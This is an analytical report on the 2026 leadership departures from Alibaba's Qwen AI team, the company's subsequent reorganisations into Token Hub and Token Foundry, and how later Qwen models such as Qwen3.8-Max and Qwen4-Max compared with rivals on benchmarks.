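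Others at Alibaba had a different view of how to make money from Qwen. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company expected models to eventually become infrastructure and planned to profit mainly from selling the computing power to run them, using open releases to help attract cloud customers.

When Lin discussed open models, he often talked about the people who used them. He recalled at the conference that Qwen had originally built a 1.8-billion-parameter model only for internal experiments. He thought it was almost unusable, but a junior colleague persuaded him to release it so that students without many chips could run experiments and graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a model between that size and 7 billion parameters, so the team built one.

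The open releases also helped Alibaba in ways that are hard to measure as sales. When people used Qwen's image editor to remove a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which made the editor useless for precise work. Lin said his team would never have noticed this without the open-source community, and the team made fixing it the main aim of a later version.

Executives had several disappointing numbers to point to:

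- **Usage.** Qwen was absent from the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the week of February 16 to 22. Models from four other Chinese companies, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek, were among the leaders.
- **Cloud sales.** ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2 percent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba Cloud had 27 percent, according to the research firm IDC.
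- **The consumer app.** Doubao peaked at 145 million daily users over the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, and the Qwen app at 73.5 million, according to QuestMobile.

Lu reported the first two comparisons, but neither is strong evidence about Lin's team. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on February 16, so the new model had at most a week to attract users before the OpenRouter count ended. OpenRouter also doesn't count people who run downloaded models themselves, as many Qwen users do. Still, Lin said in January that Qwen had once reached second place on OpenRouter, so its ranking had probably fallen. The cloud figures cover a period more than six months before Lin left, and Lu didn't specify whether they measure revenue or usage. Cloud sales also depend on prices, salespeople and existing customers.

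The app's result was better than the comparison with Doubao suggests. Zhang reported that Qwen's daily users had grown 940 percent, the fastest rate among the three leading apps, which implies that it started with about 7 million. But Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan (about $435 million) on the holiday campaign behind that growth, compared with the 1 billion yuan in cash gifts that Tencent offered to promote its own app, according to Jiaying Li (2026), in *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*. Spending on that scale makes it hard to tell how much of the growth came from the model's appeal.

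The criticism closest to Lin's own work was about Qwen3.5. LatePost reported that some executives were not fully satisfied with the model and called it a "half-finished product", but it did not name them or list the faults they saw. Some outside assessments sound milder. Recode China AI called Qwen3.5-Plus ambitious, but not the best open model available, and noted that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu had been challenging Qwen for six months. The praise from Willison and Musk was for the smaller models, most of which came out in March, whereas the executives were presumably judging the February release.

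A more specific rumour, which has no identifiable source and which Alibaba denied, was that the company had begun judging the model team by the app's number of daily users. The blogger Vonng listed this among the explanations circulating online. A research team would have good reason to resent such a target, because an app can gain users through advertising, discounts or a better design, none of which the people training the model control. The target might also lead them to favour pleasant, quick answers over harder problems that take longer to produce results.

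Lin's comments suggest that he didn't oppose building products. In January he agreed that "the model is the product" and said that researchers could act as product managers. But he expected products to come from making the model more capable. A company that wanted better results from its app within months could easily disagree, but there is no direct evidence that such a disagreement caused his resignation.

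Commercial pressure on Qwen was probably real, but its link to the departures is weaker than the restructuring's. Its clearest effect may have been indirect. Executives who thought Qwen3.5 was unfinished and open models were hard to profit from had more reason to reorganise the team that made them.

### Alibaba's account

At the March 4 meeting, Alibaba's managers presented the restructuring as an expansion. Chief talent officer Fang Jiang said it was meant to bring in more people and provide more resources, but admitted that "we didn't communicate this organizational change well enough", in Geopolitechs's translation of the 36Kr report. Executives also called the Qwen foundation model the group's top priority.

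Alibaba could hire more researchers and buy more chips for Qwen while still taking away much of Lin's job. Managers called the change an expansion, which addressed the fear that Alibaba was cutting back on Qwen but not Lin's objection to separating the stages. The reports of the meeting also contain no figures for new staff or computing power, so employees could not easily judge the promise.

Several employees told 36Kr that poor communication had added to the tension. If managers had explained the plan earlier, they might have found out how strongly Lin objected before he resigned. But a better explanation would not have changed the plan, and management was not willing to do whatever it took to get him back. The head of human resources said that nobody should be put on a pedestal and that Alibaba would not keep people at any cost, according to Recode China AI.

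On March 5, Eddie Wu approved Lin's resignation in an email to staff. He called foundation models a key long-term strategy and promised to spend more on AI research, recruit more people and continue open releases. He also announced a group of executives to coordinate resources for model development across the company, which suggests he took the complaints about resources seriously. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that Jingren Zhou would "temporarily take over" Tongyi Lab, but he already ran it, so Jiaying Li's wording, that he would continue to lead the lab, is more accurate.

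Late the same day, the company responded to the rumours about commercial targets, telling China Daily that it had never assessed the base model team on commercial metrics such as daily active users. 钛媒体 quoted a slightly different wording in Chinese, which said the team had never been given commercial targets such as daily users. The company said Qwen's goal was to "continuously push the limits of model intelligence" and eventually reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. It also called the team stable and rejected claims of a "collective resignation". On March 6, Yicai reported that, according to Alibaba, all of Qwen's services were running normally.

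The denial of user-number targets is specific, and no named person has contradicted it, but it covers only those targets. A company can put commercial pressure on researchers without setting a formal target, for instance by giving more chips to projects that customers want. The statement as reported did not address the plan to split the team, the shortage of computing power or the executives' opinion of Qwen3.5.

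The 钛媒体 commentary took the denial as a sign that commercial targets had become a serious issue, since otherwise Alibaba would not have needed to mention them. The denial is weak evidence of this, because the rumour was already public and a company would want to deny a damaging rumour whether it was true or false.

Whether the denial of a collective resignation is accurate depends mostly on what "collective" means, and there is no evidence that those who left had agreed to act together.

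### What could explain each departure

The dates rule out some explanations for Hui, who left in January. The table shows when each possible cause first appears in the reporting.

| Possible cause | Earliest known date | Could it explain Hui's exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of computing power and staff | Long-standing, according to insiders | Yes |
| Overlap with Steven Hoi's group | September 2025, when Hoi joined Tongyi Lab | Possibly |
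| Hao Zhou's arrival | January 2026 | Unlikely |
| Executives' criticism of Qwen3.5 | February 16, 2026, or later | No |
| Plan to split the Qwen team | Reported on March 4, 2026 | Only if Hui knew of it much earlier |

Hui probably decided to leave some weeks before January, because a senior researcher usually needs time to arrange a job with a new employer. Meta could offer far more computing power, and the shortage at Alibaba would have made that more attractive. Overlap with Hoi's group is a less likely reason. Both had worked on robotics, but nobody has described a conflict between them. Hui may also simply have received a good offer.

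The most specific explanation for Yu's departure is Hao Zhou's arrival, since many employees expected Hao Zhou to take over Yu's job. But it is unclear whether Alibaba brought in Hao Zhou to replace Yu or turned to him because it knew Yu was leaving. The speed of Yu's reported move to ByteDance suggests that he had been discussing it before Lin resigned.

LatePost reported that ByteDance organised work on its main models by stage and had teams compete on the same problems. If Yu did join ByteDance, he is therefore unlikely to have left Alibaba because he disliked horizontal structures or internal competition in general. He may still have objected to how Alibaba was introducing the changes, or to his own place in them.

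Kaixin Li gave the clearest reason for leaving. In posts, Li linked the decision to Lin's exit and the lost Singapore plan, and did not mention the disputes about revenue or reporting lines.

The restructuring explains Lin's departure better than it explains the others. It would have taken away much of his team and replaced a way of working he had defended for a year. Hao Zhou's arrival and the shortage of chips probably made staying less attractive, and criticism of Qwen3.5 may have too. Recode China AI mentioned another possible irritation, his January remark that China had "less than a 20% chance" of winning the AI race, but doubted that it caused his exit. Lin had actually said there was a 20 percent chance that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese, and called that "already very optimistic".

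Lin also had good alternatives. According to LatePost, several investors and large companies had been in contact with him, and some wanted him to start a company. He registered his company about ten weeks after resigning and may have had the idea before March. If he did, the restructuring affected when he left more than whether he left. None of the reports shows that he began planning a company while still at Alibaba.

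## Who replaced them, and the reorganisations that followed

Alibaba took more than six months to settle on a successor to Lin. Jingren Zhou, who already ran Tongyi Lab, stood in for him from March. Alibaba then reorganised its AI businesses three times. When Dayiheng Liu emerged as head of the Qwen language models in September, Jingren Zhou no longer managed the team.

### Who took over each function

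Liu joined Alibaba in 2021, a year after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Sichuan University, and has co-written technical reports on models from the first Qwen to Qwen3-Omni. On September 21, DoNews reported that the agenda for Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud conference, listed him as head of the "Qwen LLM" project. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* cites two employees who confirmed the appointment and said it had made the team's leadership clearer.

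Liu had already been doing much of the job. LatePost reported that in March he ran pre-training and temporarily managed the post-training and coding teams. 36Kr called him the reinforcement learning lead that month. He may have held both roles, or taken over pre-training after Lin left.

Liu's new title mentions only large language models (LLMs), whereas Lin was also responsible for models that handled images, speech and robots. It is not publicly known whether the people running those areas report to Liu.

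| Function | Start of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall lead | Junyang Lin | Jingren Zhou, temporarily | Dayiheng Liu, for the language models |
| Pre-training | Not reported | Dayiheng Liu | Not reported separately |
| Post-training | Bowen Yu | Dayiheng Liu or Hao Zhou | Hao Zhou |
| Reinforcement learning | Dayiheng Liu | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
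| Coding | Binyuan Hui, then Junyang Lin | Dayiheng Liu | Not reported separately |
| Vision-language | Shuai Bai | Shuai Bai | Shuai Bai, reportedly about to leave |

Coding had three heads in about three months, and no permanent one has been named publicly since.

### Who ran post-training in the spring

Hao Zhou, Yu's expected successor, had done AI research at Meta and Google DeepMind, and the technical report on Google's Gemini 1.0 lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). That experience suited him to the job, because reducing a chatbot's false statements is largely a post-training problem.

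The reports don't agree on when he got it:

- **March 4.** His role was still under discussion, according to 36Kr.
- **Later in March.** Liu was looking after post-training temporarily, by LatePost's account.
- **June 9.** A contributor to 钛媒体 wrote that Liu was in charge of pre-training, post-training and coding.
- **June 15.** Another contributor to the same site, in a TMTPost column, wrote both that Hao Zhou had been brought in to take over post-training and that Liu oversaw it.
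- **November 27.** Qwen denied that its head of post-training had left, and gave his name as Hao Zhou.

The June accounts can be reconciled. Both columnists used the verb 分管 (*fenguan*), which usually describes a senior manager overseeing several teams, each of which may have its own head. Hao Zhou could therefore have run the post-training team while Liu oversaw it. Alternatively, the columnists may have been repeating LatePost's March report after Liu had already handed the work over. Hao Zhou was in the job by late November, but no source gives his start date.

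### March 16: Alibaba Token Hub

Alibaba announced the first reorganisation 11 days after it confirmed Lin's departure. It put five units into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub. In a memo quoted in Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026), Eddie Wu said he would lead the group directly to "drive strategic coordination across our AI businesses". The name refers to tokens, which DIGITIMES described as the basic unit Alibaba uses to measure and charge for customers' use of its models.

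One of the five units, called Qwen, built the consumer app, a personal AI assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy*, which summarises the company's press release. This unit was not the team that Lin had led. The researchers who trained the models stayed in Tongyi Lab, another of the five. The other three sold access to models, built Wukong, a work platform for companies, and tried out new applications.

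The main change for the Qwen researchers was their lab's position within Alibaba. *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026) reports that the lab moved from the cloud business to Token Hub, which was to be one of the company's core businesses alongside cloud and e-commerce. The announcement did not change how the researchers divided their work.

A summary of Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) lists staff losses, growing competition and slower e-commerce sales among the reasons for the change. It also reports that only 50 percent of resources were in use over the Lunar New Year because separate units controlled them. "Resources" probably means computing power. If so, other departments had idle chips during the busiest weeks for Alibaba's app, and the shortage that Qwen's researchers complained about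 in March was partly due to how Alibaba allocated its chips.

### April 8: the technology committee and the Tongyi division

In the second reorganisation, Wu set up a technology committee for the whole group, with himself as chair. The other core members were Jingren Zhou, as chief AI architect; Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer; and Feifei Li, a database specialist who replaced Zhou as chief technology officer of the cloud unit. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reports the details from Wu's internal memo.

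The same memo turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit, the Tongyi large model division, still led by Jingren Zhou. The commentator 字母榜精选, in *Establishing the Token Foundry business unit*, thought that dropping the word "laboratory" signalled more emphasis on products and less on academic research. That may be right, but a name change is weak evidence of how people work.

The change in Jingren Zhou's duties mattered more. Until April, he ran both the model teams and the technology of the cloud unit that supplied their chips. After that, Feifei Li was responsible for the cloud unit's AI infrastructure, so a model team that wanted more chips had to get them from Li rather than Zhou, unless Wu or the committee stepped in.

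### June 8: Token Foundry

The third reorganisation put Wu directly in charge of the Qwen team's division. Alibaba merged the Tongyi division with Future Life Lab, a research group from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry. Bo Zheng, chief scientist of the shopping business, brought two recent models with him. HappyHorse generates video, and HappyOyster creates digital worlds that users can explore and change. Token Foundry is part of Token Hub, so Wu now led both Token Hub and one of its divisions.

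According to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Establishes "Token Factory" to Accelerate "Shovel-Making" Efforts* (2026), the division needed cooperation from the people responsible for cloud, chips and sales, which a vice-president would have struggled to get. This fits what happened in March, when Jingren Zhou could not simply give Qwen more computing power. Wu could, at least in principle, but in May he told investors that nearly every graphics chip in Alibaba's servers was in use and that customers were queueing for more, as 字母榜精选 recounted. Alibaba still had to choose between research and paying customers when allocating computing power, and it has not published how much the Qwen team receives.

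The move also brought the researchers closer to sales. Wallstreetcn reported that Alibaba set an internal target in April to increase its token revenue fivefold by the end of May and thirtyfold by the end of the year, both from early April levels. It reached the first target about two weeks early. A source told Wallstreetcn that further growth depended on the Qwen3.7-Max model. Alibaba had insisted in March that it did not assess the model team on commercial metrics, and there is no report that the token target applied to researchers. Still, a sales target that depends on the next model is likely to affect what its developers work on.

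### How much of the March plan Alibaba carried out

The plan that preceded Lin's resignation would have split the Qwen team by function. A June 14 TMTPost commentary said this had happened, with an assembly line replacing Lin's vertical team. But the three announcements covered divisions and executives, not how the Qwen researchers would divide their work. The jobs people held afterwards are better evidence of whether the split happened, but that evidence is mixed.

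Work on the different stages of training language models seems to have stayed fairly integrated. In March, Liu was responsible for pre-training, post-training and coding, and his September title covers a family of models, not a stage of training. Having one manager over several stages makes it easier to get the close cooperation Lin had wanted. However, post-training has its own prominent head, Hao Zhou, who reported directly to Jingren Zhou when he arrived. His current manager is not publicly known. If it is Liu, the language team works much as it did under Lin, but if it is Wu, the team is closer to the horizontal structure.

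Alibaba also had not fully merged the teams that did similar work, as a strictly horizontal structure would require. In November, DoNews reporters still described Shuai Bai as head of Qwen's vision-language models and Jin Xu as head of its speech work, so Qwen evidently had not moved all its speech researchers to the Bailing team. Until shortly before then, Future Life Lab, in the same division as Bai, had a separate head of multimodal understanding, Jun Song. Token Foundry also inherited two lines of video models, Tongyi's Wan and Zheng's HappyHorse.

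Alibaba therefore seems to have carried out only part of the plan. It changed the management above the Qwen team more clearly than the team's own work. Jingren Zhou had been the one level of management between Lin and the group's chief executive, Wu. By June that level was gone, and Wu ran the division himself.

### Jingren Zhou's move to chief scientist

On the day it created Token Foundry, Alibaba made Jingren Zhou chief scientist of the whole company and asked him to set up an AI Future Research Institute for long-term work. It was his third change of responsibilities in about three months.

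| Date | Jingren Zhou's position |
|---|---|
| Before March | Chief technology officer of the cloud unit and head of Tongyi Lab |
| From early March | The same posts, and temporary head of Qwen |
| April 8 | Chief AI architect and head of the Tongyi division, no longer chief technology officer of the cloud unit |
| June 8 | Chief scientist and head of the new research institute |

The company presented the title as the highest academic honour for its technical staff. Several commentators saw it as a demotion, and they had a good case as far as his authority was concerned, since he had lost control of the cloud's technology and then of the model teams. The June 9 column on 钛媒体 was more cautious about the institute, arguing that nobody could judge its importance until Alibaba had given it people and money. No figures for either have appeared.

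Within days, rumours spread that he was leaving. On June 13, DoNews repeated a claim by the online publication 智能纪元AGI that he had submitted his resignation and that Alibaba was processing it. On June 14, Alibaba called the claim a pure rumour and accused people of organising to spread it.

The June 15 TMTPost column doubted Alibaba's denial, arguing that the company's two days of silence meant that negotiations were under way and the rumour was partly true. But the claim began circulating on a Friday and Alibaba denied it that Sunday, so the weekend could explain the delay. The column cites no source for the negotiations. Jingren Zhou probably stayed, and no later report of his departure has turned up.

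The same week, Alibaba replaced Hang Chen, chief executive of its workplace app DingTalk and head of the Wukong unit in Token Hub. The TMTPost commentary of June 14 treated his removal and Lin's exit as part of one pattern, but the causes look different. A former product manager had published a 75,000-character account of overwork and confused decisions at DingTalk, and Alibaba's partners then criticised how its managers treated staff, a complaint nobody has made about Lin.

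### The November reports about Shuai Bai, Jin Xu and Hao Zhou

No senior researcher is publicly known to have left the Qwen team between March and November. Three reports about its leaders then appeared in three days.

The first concerned Shuai Bai. On November 25, 杨 (2026), in *消息称阿里千问Qwen-VL负责人白帅即将离职* ("Shuai Bai, head of Alibaba's Qwen-VL, said to be leaving soon"), cited people familiar with the matter who said he had already begun a long leave. They did not know where he was going. Bai had joined DAMO Academy in 2021 and worked on OFA with Lin, Chang Zhou and Jingren Zhou, so he was one of the last remaining members of the group that built Alibaba's early models for text and images.

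杨 also reported that Jun Song had recently left Future Life Lab, where he had worked on dialogue systems and on software that interprets product listings on Taobao. Accounts differed on whether he was starting a company or joining a business connected to Alibaba. His exit was a loss to Token Foundry, but he came from the shopping business and had not belonged to Lin's team.

A day later, *阿里千问语音Omni负责人徐进即将离职* ("Jin Xu, head of speech and Omni at Alibaba's Qwen, is about to leave") (李, 2026) reported that Jin Xu was also leaving, again citing unnamed sources. Xu joined Alibaba in 2023 after a doctorate at Tsinghua University. He led the Qwen-Omni models and worked on Qwen's speech recognition and speech generation.

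On November 27, an online account called Top华人科创社 published an article claiming that Hao Zhou had left. Qwen denied it within hours and said it would sue. In its statement, printed in 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), Qwen pointed out that the article had even got his name wrong, using 浩 instead of 昊. Both characters are pronounced *hào*, and the June 15 TMTPost column contains the same error, so the mistake proves little about the quality of the account's information. The denial is stronger evidence, because it named the person and the claim and would have been embarrassing if he had left a week later.

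Qwen added that false information about the model team had appeared repeatedly and that it would take legal action against those responsible, as 凤凰网科技's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026) also reported. This could refer to the stories about Bai and Xu, but the statement named neither. Alibaba had by then specifically denied the stories about Jingren Zhou and Hao Zhou, and it would probably have done the same for Bai and Xu if the stories about them were false. It is therefore more likely than not that Bai and Xu left, though this is still unconfirmed. No newer report on any of the three had turned up by early December.

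| Who | Position | What was reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jingren Zhou | Chief scientist | Had resigned (June) | Denied by Alibaba |
| Jun Song | Multimodal lead, Future Life Lab | Had left (November) | Reported, not confirmed |
| Shuai Bai | Head of Qwen's vision-language models | About to leave (November) | Unnamed sources, not confirmed |
| Jin Xu | Head of Qwen's speech and Omni models | About to leave (November) | Unnamed sources, not confirmed |
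| Hao Zhou | Head of post-training | Had left (November) | Denied by Qwen |

The public record therefore contains one confirmed burst of departures from the Qwen team, in the first months of 2026, and possibly the start of a second in November. A steadier loss of junior researchers could easily have gone unreported, because Chinese technology sites mostly cover people in leadership roles.

The November reports may have come when they did because Alibaba had released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, and researchers often finish a big project before they leave. Lin's resignation also followed a release, by one day. Five people are known to have run the team's main functions at the start of the year: Lin, Yu, Hui, Bai and Liu, who led reinforcement learning. If Bai leaves, Liu will be the only one of the five still on the team.

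## What Qwen has released since the departures

Alibaba released four flagship models between April and November 2026, at shorter intervals than before Junyang Lin left. This pace is hard to reconcile with an investor's forecast to 36Kr in March that losing the departing researchers could delay Qwen by at least six months to a year. Outsiders cannot measure a delay directly because Alibaba doesn't publish a schedule for its models, but they can check how often new models came out and how those models compared with rivals at the time.

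### The main releases

Most of the independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. It has revised the index substantially since January, and the same model usually scores lower on newer editions, so scores are only comparable within an edition. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) gives Qwen3.5, the February model, a score of 45 on the January edition. The company rescored it at 34 on the summer edition.

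| Model | Released in 2026 | Parameters | Weights | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | By April 26 | About 1 trillion | Closed | 51.8 (January edition) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 20 | Not reported | Closed | 57 (January edition) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2 | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion active | Open, text only | 58 (summer edition) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27 billion | Open | 52 (summer edition) |
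| Qwen3.8-Max, updated | September | Not reported | Closed | 34 (autumn edition) |
| Qwen4-Max | November 16 | 2.4 trillion, 71 billion active | Closed | No independent score found |

The April entry comes from *Qwen: Qwen3.6 Max Preview* in Design for Online's model directory. The directory assessed the preview on April 26, so the release may have been some days earlier. Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026) gives the May date. The August score for Qwen3.8-Max is from DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives 56, probably from a slightly different revision of the index, since its figures for two other models are also one to three points lower.

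### Intervals before and after March

Before the departures, Alibaba released Qwen3 on April 28, 2025, Qwen3-Max on September 24, Qwen3-Max-Thinking in late January 2026 and Qwen3.5 on February 16. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* gives the first two dates. These four general-purpose flagships came out 98 days apart on average, and the next four, up to Qwen4-Max, averaged 68 days. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and the Qwen3.6 preview were smaller steps. Without them, the average interval still fell, from 147 days to 91.

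Qwen has released models more often, apparently without doing less each time. On the summer edition of the index, Qwen3.5 scored 34, Qwen3.7-Max 47 and Qwen3.8-Max 58.

The time between new architectures is a stricter test of the team's pace than the number of new versions. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 architecture, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a detailed reading of Alibaba's launch post for Qwen4-Max. The next new architecture was Qwen4-Max, which came nine months after Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 had come out nearly ten months after Qwen3, so by this measure the team worked at about the same pace as before.

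Qwen4-Max processes long inputs with less computation than its predecessor. In an ordinary attention layer, a model compares each token with every token before it, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. In both Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, three of every four layers instead compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Qwen4-Max changes the fourth layer, which now selects relevant blocks of text and ignores the rest. It also adds a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, with 328 billion parameters on top of the 2.4 trillion.

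Alibaba reported that pre-training finished without any sudden jumps in the error, which are common at this scale. In its in-house tests, the pre-trained model predicted text 5 to 13 percent better than the pre-trained version of Qwen3.8-Max, with a quarter fewer active parameters. It also beat Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GLM-5.3, but Alibaba didn't label those two as pre-trained versions. If they had been post-trained, the comparison was unfair, because post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting raw text.

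### Qwen among its rivals

The table compares Qwen with two Chinese rivals and the leading American model on the same index. Readers can compare scores within each column, but not between editions.

| | February | End of May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index edition | January | January | Summer | Autumn |
| Qwen | 45 | 57 | 58 | 34 (September model) |
| Kimi | 47 | 54 | 60 | 46 |
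| DeepSeek | 42 | 52 | 53 | 33 |
| Leading US model | At least 51 | 61 | About 63 | About 57 to 58 |

The February and May columns use the same edition, so they are the best two to compare. Between them, Qwen went from two points behind Kimi to three points ahead, and its gap to the leading US model narrowed from at least six points to four. Qwen was already in a weak position in January, under Lin, when its closed Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored only 40, behind models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026).

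DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked Qwen3.7-Max seventh in the world, which understates its standing. In a May 31 copy of the index, published in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max tied with three other entries at 57, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 held three of the top seven places at different settings. Alibaba tied with Google for third among companies.

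Because the investor forecast a delay, it helps to measure how long Qwen took to match the leading scores. GPT-5.2 led with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced the January edition, as DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported. Alibaba first passed that score in April, more than three months later. Claude Opus 4.8 led at the end of May. It must have come out that month, because Anthropic's best model in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) was still Opus 4.7 on April 30. Qwen3.8-Max matched Opus 4.8 on August 2, a lag of two to three months. If the departures had set Qwen back six months by then, the lag should have grown.

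The position in late 2026 is less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models with 46 on the autumn edition, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On December 3, Kimi was three months behind the US frontier on a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The September version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34 on the autumn edition, well behind Kimi but close to the best models from Tencent (35), DeepSeek (33) and Zhipu (32).

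Qwen4-Max should score higher than that, but the only available comparisons are from Alibaba. It came first in 4 of the 16 tests in the launch post, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12. Qwen4-Max trailed in most of the tests even though Alibaba chose them, so it is probably somewhat behind the strongest models overall.

### Coding, post-training and vision

**Coding**, which Binyuan Hui and then Lin had led, still looked strong in August. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fourth on a web programming leaderboard based on blind votes, with a rating of 1,667 to Claude Opus 5's 1,686. By the usual formula for such ratings, Qwen would win about 47 percent of matchups against Claude.

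The November results are more mixed. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. But *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) cites charts in which the model scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. The loss of Hui may not explain the Terminal-Bench result, because Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Hui helped to build, was already more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model on an earlier version of the test.

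**Post-training**, Bowen Yu's area, can be judged partly by whether a model admits when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
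| Qwen3.5 (February) | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (May) | 31 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | 31 | 28 | 41 |

The three models had about the same amount of knowledge, but Qwen3.7-Max guessed far less than Qwen3.5. Qwen3.8-Max guessed more than Qwen3.7-Max, though still less than Qwen3.5. The improvement came after Yu left, but there is little basis for crediting his successor, Hao Zhou. Zhou's start date is unknown, and Qwen3.5, the February model, was a smaller, open model from a different line.

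Alibaba put much of its effort on Qwen3.8-Max into reinforcement learning for office and coding work. It varied the length of the training tasks, the complexity of the folders the model worked in and the software that connected the model to its tools. The scoring system ran the model's code, checked text and images against written criteria and used other agents to inspect the results. Qwen3.8-Max has a rating of 1,739 on GDPval-AA, which compares models on realistic professional tasks. That is 468 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, which means it would win about 94 percent of comparisons between the two.

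The gain was expensive. Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on that test instead of 14, and because the test resends the whole history at each step, the model read 15 times as much text. Its average cost per task on the Intelligence Index more than doubled, to $1.14, while Kimi K3 scored slightly higher for $0.86. Alibaba seems to have treated the higher cost as a problem to fix. On its in-house test of office work, Qwen4-Max cut the average cost per task from $4.43 to $1.67.

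**Vision** is different because its head, Shuai Bai, stayed until at least November, though the group lost Kaixin Li, a contributor. In March, two small Qwen3.5 models had the best scores for their size on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked second on a vision leaderboard with a score of 1,301, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,315.

By August, coding and post-training had not noticeably fallen behind vision, which suggests that losing a leader did not quickly damage a group's work. But the three groups work on the same models, so better pre-training could have hidden a problem in any one group.

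### Whether Alibaba kept releasing open models

On March 5, Eddie Wu promised staff that Alibaba would continue its open releases. The company has since published the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a version of Qwen3.8-Max.

Qwen3.8-Max was more open than any Max model released under Lin. Alibaba had kept the weights of its Max models private since the line began in January 2025. When it announced Qwen3.8-Max, it promised to publish the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026), and it did. The published version cannot read images or handle the full million tokens of input, and large companies that sell access to it or build coding assistants on it need a separate licence. Qwen3.5 had come with the much freer Apache 2.0 licence, though Alibaba had earlier limited commercial use of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

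Qwen4-Max is therefore more a return to the usual policy than a break with it. Alibaba said smaller Qwen4 models would follow as open releases, but by November 17 it had published no Qwen4 weights and given no sizes or release dates for the smaller models. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* also reported that the small and medium models would come out in stages.

Alibaba has kept its strength in small models. In August, Qwen3.8-27B came within one point of two much larger models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model (1.7 trillion). Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called Qwen3.8-27B "a truly astonishing model". It can run on a good laptop, so it suits the students and small companies that had made Qwen popular.

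Qwen is less prominent among the top open models than it was in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was the second-best open model when it came out, but Zhipu released the higher-scoring GLM-5.3 on August 14. In November, the only Qwen model in Artificial Analysis's main comparison of open models was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 20. The comparison left out Qwen3.8-Max, which is also open and would probably rank much higher. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture from October (Lambert, 2026), includes Qwen3 in its timeline of key open models but no later Qwen release. The timeline therefore omits Qwen3.5, which Lin's team built, so Qwen's standing may have started to decline before he left.

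### Why the releases cannot settle the question

The forecast looks wrong so far, at least if it meant a visible delay, but the departures may still have done harm.

Timing is the biggest difficulty. Large models take months to prepare and train, so Lin's team had probably done much of the work on the April and May models before March. Even Qwen3.8-Max reused the Qwen3.5 design. Qwen4-Max is the first flagship where the new leadership clearly had time to make most of the decisions, and it also lacks an independent score. February to May is therefore the cleanest before-and-after comparison but the least likely to show any damage from the departures.

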